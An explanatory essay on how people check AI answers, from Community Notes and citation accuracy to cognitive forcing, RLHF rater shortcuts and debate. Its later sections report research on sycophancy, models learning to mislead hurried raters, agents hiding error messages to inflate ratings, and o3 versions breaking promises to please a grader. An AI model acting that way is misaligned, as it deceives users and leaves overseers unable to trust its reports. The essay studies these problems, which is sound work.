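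Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI bots wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, says X itself runs the six that dominate. The volunteers who rate notes are therefore the main independent check on X's own writing, but their ratings don't show whether they opened the sources or just thought the note sounded right.

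### Can a crowd of laypeople match professionals?

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen, Antonio Arechar and colleagues tested whether laypeople could do a fact-checker's job. Three professional fact-checkers researched each of 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. On Mechanical Turk, 1,128 Americans judged the articles' accuracy from only the headline and opening sentence. The average rating from a small group balanced between Democrats and Republicans agreed with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals agreed with each other.

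That result is impressive for people who did no research, but the professionals often disagreed with each other, so the standard was not very high. The laypeople were also paid, and nobody asked them to look anything up. The experiment therefore shows that groups can often recognise dubious news, but it provides little evidence about how hard volunteers work.

Averaging a group's judgments doesn't help when most people make the same mistake, and neither does a majority vote among paid raters. Somebody in the group has to know the answer or look it up to catch the error.

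Volunteers often check facts by looking them up in the work of professionals. According to Miller and colleagues, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) found that notes were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources when they addressed misinformation that others had already documented. AI writers also often cite news agencies and fact-checking sites. If Community Notes led to cuts in professional fact-checking, volunteers and AI writers would have fewer good sources.

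Allen and Arechar's team could choose a politically balanced group, but volunteer checkers are whoever signs up. The people who rated collaborative notes were mostly experienced contributors, and their viewpoints were more polarised than other raters'. The Oversight Board cites research showing that American contributors tend to write notes on their opponents' posts and to rate their own side's notes as helpful. Bridging limits the effect of biased ratings, but a post still goes without a note if no volunteer wants to write one.

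Partisanship can also be useful, because people who dislike a post have a reason to put time into finding its errors. If both sides do this, they can catch each other's mistakes. They are less likely to catch a mistake that both sides find convenient or that neither cares about.

### Leaving the page to check it

People can also learn to check more like professionals. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. In one task, participants compared two professional-looking sites. One belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main association of US children's doctors, and the other to the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples.

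The historians and students tended to stay on a site and judge it by its design, its references and how reasonable it sounded. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs and looked for other sources on the organisation behind it. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*. All the fact-checkers concluded that the Academy was more reliable, while historians often thought both sites were reliable and most students preferred the College. Lateral reading can be faster as well as more accurate, because a minute spent finding out who runs a site may make a close reading unnecessary.

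In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested whether schools could teach the habit. High-school teachers gave six 50-minute lessons on it as part of a government course. Among 499 students, those who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than similar students who didn't.

The test measured whether students could evaluate sources when asked, but not whether they would bother to when they saw a post on their phone. The hospital staff who closed their phishing training within seconds are a reason to doubt that they would. A community note avoids this problem for most readers, because one volunteer leaves the page to find what other sources say and adds it to the post for everyone else.

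### What volunteers leave unchecked

Volunteers seem to like seeing their work make a difference. Laprevotte cites a finding that people were far more likely to write a second note if X showed their first. Miller and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that raters also find it satisfying when a note they rated is later shown. But X shows only about one in eleven notes written by humans, so the public never sees what most newcomers write.

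Volunteers also concentrate on widely seen posts, where corrections do the most good. Notes on posts with few viewers rarely collect the 10 ratings they need. Divisive subjects attract plenty of raters, but those raters can't agree. In R Street Institute's data, X showed 5.7% of human notes on politics and 11.2% of those on celebrities and entertainment. De and colleagues cite research showing that notes tend to appear on topics that are easier to fact-check.

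Meta's Community Notes system shows how far volunteers' choices can differ from those of professional fact-checkers. In 2025 Meta ended its partnership with fact-checkers in the United States and introduced a system based on X's published algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* (Mündges, 2026) reports that about 900 notes were visible after six months. By September 2026 Meta was reporting 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, which *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) calculates as 0.036 notes per contributor. According to its *Community Notes* page, Meta has begun testing the system in 16 Latin American countries.

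Meta says it now labels twice as many US posts a day as it did with professional fact-checkers, but they are mostly different posts. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a community note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. The Instagram posts without one included false claims about children's vaccines and the health benefits of nicotine pouches. AFP's choices are an imperfect measure of what matters, but a parent deciding on a vaccine has more at stake than someone reading celebrity gossip.

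Volunteers are even less suited to checking a chatbot's private answers. They make 304 ratings for each AI note that gets published, which takes more than seven hours at a minute and a half per rating. That can be worthwhile for a post with a million readers, but the assistant's answer about ibuprofen has one reader, and no volunteer will see it.

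## What kinds of help make checking cheaper without inviting deference?

The man with the sore back has to check the answer about ibuprofen himself, but the assistant could make this easier by adding an explanation, a confidence score, a link to the NHS page, or the sentence on that page that mentions ibuprofen. It could also ask what he thinks before it answers. Some of these shorten the check, while others mostly make people more likely to agree with the answer.

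### When does an explanation help?

Before Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze studies, most experiments had found that an AI's explanations didn't reduce overreliance. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

A route drawn on a maze makes an AI's answer easier to check, and so does a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace. But suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most. Even if the highlighted praise is real, the review may still end by calling the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to check the classification, so the highlighting saves no work.

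Fok and Weld compare the helpful cases to a class of computer science problems that are slow to solve but quick to check. Colouring a large map with three colours so that no neighbours match may take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border. A small change to the question can change what the checker needs to see, though. A route to one exit proves that you can reach that exit, but not that it is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld suggest that you would need to see the shortest route to each exit to check that.

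Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation made it possible to verify the AI's answer. In five it did, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the pair did better than either alone in only three, and in those three it also did so without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations made verification possible, after the results were known.

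The strongest counterexample comes from factory and medical inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports experiments in which people made better decisions when the AI's advice came with explanations. With explanations, they also overruled correct advice less often, so part of the gain may have come from trusting a good AI more rather than from checking it better. In the medical experiment, explanations did not detectably improve the rate at which people found disease.

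An explanation can also help an inspector without proving anything, for instance by pointing to where the AI suspects a defect. Fok and Weld's theory allows for this because they treat verification as a matter of degree. That makes the theory more plausible but harder to refute, since almost any helpful explanation could count as making verification a little easier.

### Passages or explanations?

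Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three kinds of help. They asked 162 people on Prolific to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened species, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI.

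| Help | Seconds per correct judgment | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 41% | 98% |

The last two columns are approximate and calculated from the reported overall accuracy and acceptance rates. The explanation cut the time by 45%, but people who read it missed more than half of the wrong answers. These misses barely showed in overall accuracy, which was between 81% and 86% in all three groups, because people who accept nearly everything also accept nearly all the right answers.

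These people weren't skipping the check, since the researchers left out anyone who hadn't opened most of the help. But the explanations were unusually one-sided, because the researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, even though they told participants that a different AI would check it. An AI told to look for mistakes might have done less harm.

The paragraphs worked well for simple facts. For lists and summaries, people seemed to do best with the full article, probably because three paragraphs can leave out something important.

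### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied both what help to give people and which sentences to give them. They trained a version of Gemini to check the 1,918 sentences described earlier. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and used the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of runs that agreed with this verdict.

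The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest brought overall accuracy to 89.3%.

This method, *confidence-based routing*, reduces the number of sentences people have to check by 85%. The AI's verdict was wrong on about 40% of the sentences routed to people, compared with 8% of the rest. However, nobody checks the rest, which still contain about 125 wrong verdicts. Routing also works only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, as this one was.

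The researchers then tested nine kinds of help on the doubtful sentences, each with a different group of raters, and compared them with no help. Here are three of the ten results:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
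| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Search results with quotations were the only help that detectably improved overall accuracy. Software guaranteed that each quotation appeared word for word on the web page, so raters didn't have to wonder whether the AI had made it up.

In a follow-up with 264 people, the majority vote of raters who saw this evidence was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Combining those votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the best result in the research.

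Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice, because the follow-up was open to people who had taken part before. In a later wave, experienced raters reached 90.3% with routing and no help, and 90.5% with evidence. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which may make routing look slightly better than it is. Even so, the case for routing is stronger than the case for the evidence.

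### Why verdicts and confidence scores misled people

A rater who sees only quotations still has to decide what they prove. A rater who sees a verdict can simply agree with it, and the AI's reasoning provides an argument for agreeing even when the verdict is wrong. When the AI was wrong, raters did detectably worse than unassisted raters if they saw its verdict with reasoning or a confidence score, but not if they saw the verdict alone.

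The confidence scores should have served as a warning, since they were fairly accurate and never exceeded 62% on these sentences. But a rater can't tell from a score of 60% which claim is doubtful or why, so they still have to do the whole check or go along with the AI.

Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80% of their ratings were right. These raters took longer, and those without help did better on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% right, compared with 61.4% without the bonus). But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than raters without help.

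Bonuses did reduce overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that people can spot a wrong route by looking harder at the maze, but reading a wrong argument more closely may only make it more convincing. If so, these raters were willing to check but couldn't see what was wrong.

Quotations improved the checks made by Jain and colleagues' raters but didn't save them time. Every form of help slowed these raters, and search results alone slowed them most. Irons and colleagues' paragraphs replaced a longer article, but Jain and colleagues' raters could already search the web, so the help gave them more to read.

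The benefit also disappeared as raters improved. In the later wave, unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%, and showing them evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. The AI was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so following it was now less likely to correct a rater's mistake and more likely to introduce one. An employer who tested an assistant on new raters would therefore need to test it again a few months later.

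### What do people make of highlights and links?

Some AI tools colour the parts of an answer by level of confidence. In principle, this could solve the problem with a single confidence score by showing people which sentence to check.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested coloured highlighting that marks the AI's confidence in what it says. In the experiment, 4,927 US adults read answers from Google's AI search summaries to questions such as how often adults need vaccines, then rated how much they trusted them. Highlighting lowered trust whether it marked confidence as high or low, although designers intend it to make people doubt only the weaker passages. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so we don't know whether the colours helped anyone find a mistake.

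Links to sources had the opposite effect. They raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented by the AI as when they were valid. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations chosen at random also raised trust. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because of what they found or because suspicious people are more likely to check.

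Sources help people who use them. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources helped people reject wrong answers, while explanations made them rely on the AI more. But Pew Research Center found that Google users almost never click the links in its summaries. So for most readers, a citation makes an answer more credible but doesn't lead them to check it.

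### How often does a citation support its sentence?

Opening a source saves little effort if it doesn't support the claim. Researchers have measured how often it does, with very different results.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation in Google's summaries. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the summary said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. Among summaries for high-risk questions, 17.6% had no citations, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

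*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found a much lower failure rate. Of 98,020 claims in Google's summaries, the cited pages failed to support 11.0%, including 4.1% where a page contradicted the claim or the pages disagreed. But the study counted a claim as supported if any page cited anywhere in the summary supported it. The median summary cited eight pages, so a reader might have to open several to find the right one. The questions were also easier, since they came from trending searches, and more than half of the summaries were about sport or entertainment.

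Chatbots have similar problems. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and controlled tests of their models. Of all claims, including those with no citation, 30% to 46% were supported by the citation right after them. Many of the rest had support in another cited page, or in a page the chatbot had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any page it had found, and these were the least accurate.

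AI research tools, which write long reports from many sources, give a reader even more to check. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the claim. Someone who opens a link and glances at the headline will therefore miss most of the bad citations.

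The models' citations became less reliable when they searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of its citations that supported the claim fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The test was strict, because a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. Developers have also released newer models since. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, but it also cites a 2026 benchmark on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

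Judging citations is difficult partly because it takes two measures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines *citation accuracy* as the share of citations that support their sentence, and *citation thoroughness* as the share of all the available support that the answer cites. In its example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, but its sources would have allowed ten accurate citations. Its accuracy is therefore 57% (4/7) and its thoroughness 40% (4/10). A tool could score 100% on accuracy by citing a source for one easily supported sentence and none for the rest.

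Even unreliable citations can save time for someone who opens them. Suppose it takes half a minute to check a cited page, and another 2.4 minutes to search from scratch if the page doesn't support the claim. If 56.7% of citations support their claims, checking a claim takes about a minute and a half on average. If 89% do, it takes about 45 seconds. Without citations, it would take 2.4 minutes.

An answer can be wrong even when the cited page supports it, because the page itself may be wrong or incomplete. Agnoli and colleagues compared the summaries with criteria written by doctors and found no relationship between how well the sources supported a summary and how accurate it was.

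### Making people think before they agree

Another approach is to make agreeing harder. *Cognitive forcing* interrupts people so that they have to think before accepting an answer. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and pauses for this purpose. An AI tool can do this by asking for the user's answer first or by delaying its own.

Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than simply showing explanations did, but the better people performed with a design, the less they tended to like and trust it. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to avoid such designs. Cognitive forcing also helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the customers who most need it may benefit least.

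Later work suggests that the choice of question matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to consider what the plan assumed, some what would happen if a step changed, some both, and some neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more tiring. Asking both questions didn't help further and may have done harm. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a designer relying on their opinions would have chosen the less effective one.

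Interruptions can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which cognitive forcing may have made people defer to AI more, and notes that doctors who see too many alerts grow tired of them. If a question appears before every answer, people could soon start clicking through it, as they do with certificate warnings in Chrome.

A stricter method is to hide the AI's answer from the person. The person and the AI judge the same case separately, and software combines their judgments. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this improves accuracy compared with giving people the AI's advice. People can't defer to an answer they haven't seen, but they have to do the whole task each time, so checking takes no less effort. Routing only doubtful cases to this method reduces the total work.

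A tool can also show the evidence before the answer. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built one for food scientists after watching five people use an ordinary chatbot with tables of evidence beside it. Some of them had settled on the chatbot's answer too early or trusted the tables too much. Six people with food-science experience then tried the new tool. They looked through the evidence before seeing the answer and traced some mistakes back to that evidence. The study was too small to show how many more errors people would catch.

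The evidence can have gaps that are hard to see. When someone asked the earlier version why spinach was good for gout, the software recognised gout but never looked up spinach. The only sign was a missing row in a table. Lee and colleagues found that people couldn't check for information that was missing from both the evidence and their own knowledge.

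## What does a model learn from careless judgments?

A rater who accepts a wrong answer about ibuprofen without checking can affect everyone who later asks a similar question, while a user who does the same usually puts one person at risk. The rater's mistake can spread because in RLHF the reward model applies what it learned from raters' choices to far more answers than the raters read. If raters who haven't checked tend to pick the longer answer, the assistant learns to write longer answers, whether or not they are true.

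### A rater who checks 30% of the time

Suppose a rater compares two answers to whether a patient can take ibuprofen with ramipril. The short one correctly says no, and the long one says yes. The rater checks 30% of the time and then always picks the right answer. Otherwise, the rater picks the longer one, so the wrong answer wins 70% of comparisons.

Reward models usually turn such percentages into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. Here the wrong answer scores ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, more than the right one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of the next step, in which the chance that the trained assistant gives an answer is proportional to

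*original chance × e^(β × score)*

where *β* measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. With these two answers, training multiplies the odds of the wrong one by 7/3 when *β* is 1, and by about 69 when *β* is 5.

The table shows what happens if the assistant originally gave the wrong answer 20% of the time. The last column is for a second rater, who also checks 30% of the time but otherwise tosses a coin.

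| Training pressure (*β*) | Wrong answers if the rater otherwise picks the longer one | Wrong answers if the rater otherwise tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 37% | 12% |
| 2 | 58% | 7% |
| 5 | 95% | 1% |

The two raters are equally lazy, but the coin-tosser picks the right answer 65% of the time, while the rater who falls back on length picks the wrong one about 70% of the time. More data from coin-tossers makes the right answer's lead clearer, but more data from raters who fall back on length only strengthens the reward model's preference for the wrong answer. Under strong training, the assistant then gives the wrong answer more often than those raters chose it.

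An employer could easily miss the difference. If the longer answer is right in half of all pairs, both raters score 65% on gold questions overall. To tell them apart, the employer would have to look only at pairs where the longer answer is wrong. The raters would score 30% and 65% on those pairs.

### Why random mistakes do less harm

Reward models can tolerate many random mistakes in the human ratings used to train them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with 25% of its ratings corrupted still chose the better answer 80.4% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, close to its result with clean data. With 100% corrupted, it did little better than chance. Random errors did more damage on reasoning and difficult conversations than on safety questions, so careful ratings may matter most on the tasks that are hardest to check.

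*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a rule for a related kind of training, in which a checker approves or rejects one answer at a time. The model improves as long as the checker approves right answers more often than wrong ones. For example, a checker who examines 30% of answers and approves all the others would approve every right answer and 70% of wrong ones. The difference is 30 percentage points, so the model still improves, but more slowly.

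That rule assumes the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls such errors random, and others systematic if they also depend on another property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with automated checkers that wrongly accepted answers containing a trigger word. When the trigger was "python" and it worked every time, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost normally.

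A likely reason is that a right answer earned the reward more reliably than the trick did. If so, even occasional checks can protect training, as long as the model can answer correctly and a right answer scores better than the trick. In the ibuprofen example, the second condition fails because the short right answer usually scores lower than the long wrong one.

### Which shortcuts do raters share?

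*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that the answers people choose tend to be longer than the ones they reject, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length. Reward models can also overvalue bullet points and numbered lists, according to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), perhaps because raters' preferred answers used them more often. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters may default to the longer answer when they are tired, don't care, or find the content hard to judge.

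Raters who work under the same conditions may also make the same mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful work could shift many raters' choices in the same direction, and that averaging their ratings would not remove the shift. They propose ways to test this but have no data yet.

The preference for length is hard to remove because longer answers are often better. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections that weakened the link between length and reward. Both made the reward model worse at predicting people's choices overall and more than doubled its failures on questions where people favoured the longer answer. Removing one shortcut can also push training towards another, most likely agreeing with the user or sounding confident.

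*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. To measure how often reward models encourage it, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong guess to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the corrections.

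They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On questions where the reward model favoured agreement, choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic. On the other questions, it made a correction more likely. So whether strong training does harm depends on which answers the reward model favours.

Raters may favour agreement for reasons other than carelessness. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some may prefer an answer that sounds supportive, while others may share the user's mistaken belief. Looking up the facts would help those who share the belief, but not necessarily those who prefer a supportive answer. The researchers also predict, without testing it, that the bias towards agreement will be worse when the person who asked the question rates the answers.

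### Training a model to convince people in a hurry

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) was the first systematic test of whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at fooling people. It compared models before and after training on two tasks, using 250 questions for each.

In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. They could earn up to $9 for a confident correct judgment.

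The researchers trained the story model once with a general reward model, based on ordinary users' choices between chatbot answers, and once with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programs, they imitated a hurried human by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests available, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

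| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models gave barely any more right answers, but their mistakes were harder to catch. The story models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and statistics. The programs often passed every test that an evaluator wrote but still failed the full set.

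People spent no less time checking the models' work after training than before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times, and their average time on the programs rose from 540 to 558 seconds. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore mainly about people who couldn't find the mistake in the time they had. But training with only the two easiest tests also reasonably represents raters who could check more and don't. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models got more answers right and misled people much less often when they were wrong.

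### How well does that experiment hold up?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original experiment's code. It cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model didn't have enough text to work out the answer, and it gave the reward model none of the story. Neither model could determine which answer was right, so the model being trained could only learn to sound right.

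They repeated the training with the general reward model, this time showing both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy was close to chance, so access to the story made a large difference.

This criticism is convincing for the story task, but it covers only part of the original evidence. Chandna and colleagues retrained just one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may explain why the programs became harder to read. These limits might have inflated the results, but Chandna and colleagues did not test the task without them.

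Wen and colleagues' models did mislead the people who judged them, but it is now unclear how often normal training produces such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they think it has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

Wen and colleagues' first author said the reward model's view was deliberately limited because people in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. A reward model that never sees the story is an extreme version of a rater who never opens the source. Such a rater can reward arguments for being persuasive but will reward true ones only by luck.

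### When raters see only part of the work

AI agents now do much of their work out of sight, and a rater may see only a short log or final report. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed RLHF in this situation. The rater can judge only how good the work looks, so training maximises that instead of how good the work is.

Suppose an agent tries to install a piece of software and fails. It can leave the error message in the log or use a command that hides it. A visible failure is worth −10 to the user, a hidden one −12 because the user doesn't know what to fix, and skipping the installation 0. A rater who sees no error message thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the agent skipped the step, and so values the result at 0.25 × −12 = −3. Hiding the error therefore raises the rater's estimate from −10 to −3, even though it lowers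 the actual value to the user from −10 to −12. To remove this advantage, the rater would have to put the chance of a hidden failure at 83% or higher.

Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an agent makes the rater overestimate its work by more than the best possible agent would, and so earns a better rating.

Suspicious raters cause a problem too. Some installers print nothing when they succeed, and a rater who distrusts silence may mark down a successful installation. The agent then learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, which means correcting a rater's low opinion at the expense of the work. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, compares it to a child who carries a broom through the living room, where the parents are trying to watch television, to show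 them that cleaning is under way.

The main theorem concerns cases where the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not actually the best. In these cases, if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, an agent trained on those ratings must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The theorem applies even to a rater who weighs all the visible evidence sensibly. But a rater who could open the full log and never does will give the same ratings as one who has no access to it, so the agent will learn the same things from both.

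A developer can try to correct for what raters don't see. In four tests with a simulated rater, Lang and colleagues gave the training method exact information about what the rater believed after seeing each log. This produced the best behaviour in three tests, but in the fourth the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent has switched off error messages, so the ratings contain no information about how much the user minds their being off.

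### What happened when users did the rating

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that these ratings probably amplified the problem.

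OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The update did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the next day the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

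OpenAI trained the model partly on users' approval, then released it partly because users approved of it. Users' liking for agreeable answers could therefore bias the model in training and then help the biased model pass the test. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than users' approval.

The episode also fits Shapira and colleagues' prediction, because ChatGPT users were rating answers to their own questions. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode isn't a clean test of the prediction. It also isn't evidence about paid raters, because nobody had asked these users to check whether the answers were true, and a thumbs-up takes one tap and often means only that someone liked the answer. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on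 short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Learning to please the grader

Beyond individual shortcuts, a model could learn a general strategy of working out what its grader will reward and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model that acts to please the grader and one that acts to help the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful work.

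To separate the two, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They copied each version and trained the copies further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and in another's these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

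| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise if the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more responsive to what it had read about the grader. Harmless choices of coding style showed the same trend when averaged over 14 tests, though it was weaker or uncertain in some tests. An employer might therefore need to do more than fix one known shortcut, since the model could look for another.

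Højmark and colleagues studied one training run and mostly short programming tasks, with an automated program as the grader. A human rater's habits are less consistent and may be harder for a model to learn, so we can't infer from the results how strongly a model would side with human raters, or whether careless raters would make that tendency worse.

A direct test would have careful and careless people rate the same answers, train a separate model on each set of ratings, and compare how often the two models are right. None of these studies did that. The comparison would show how much an employer gains by paying for diligence, for instance with the bonuses and planted errors described earlier. Some of the bias would probably remain even with careful raters, because a rater can read every source and still prefer the answer that agrees with the user.

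## Do scalable oversight proposals assume a diligent judge?

In ordinary RLHF, a rater judges a whole answer. Scalable oversight methods use AI to replace that task with an easier one "where human judgment can be relied upon", as UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, puts it. This helps judges who couldn't answer the original question and saves time for those who could. A programmer might be able to work out whether a long piece of AI-written code is safe, but few companies could pay for a week of that work on every change. The judge still has to answer the easier question, though, and an inattentive person can get even that wrong.

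### How debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue with each other. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. After training, the developer can use the systems' answers without holding a debate.

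Suppose one system tells the man with the sore back that he can take ibuprofen with ramipril, and the other disagrees. The first points out that the NHS allows daily aspirin, a similar painkiller. The second replies that this applies only to 75mg of aspirin, and that the same NHS page lists ibuprofen among the painkillers to ask a doctor about. The judge can then settle the matter by reading two sentences.

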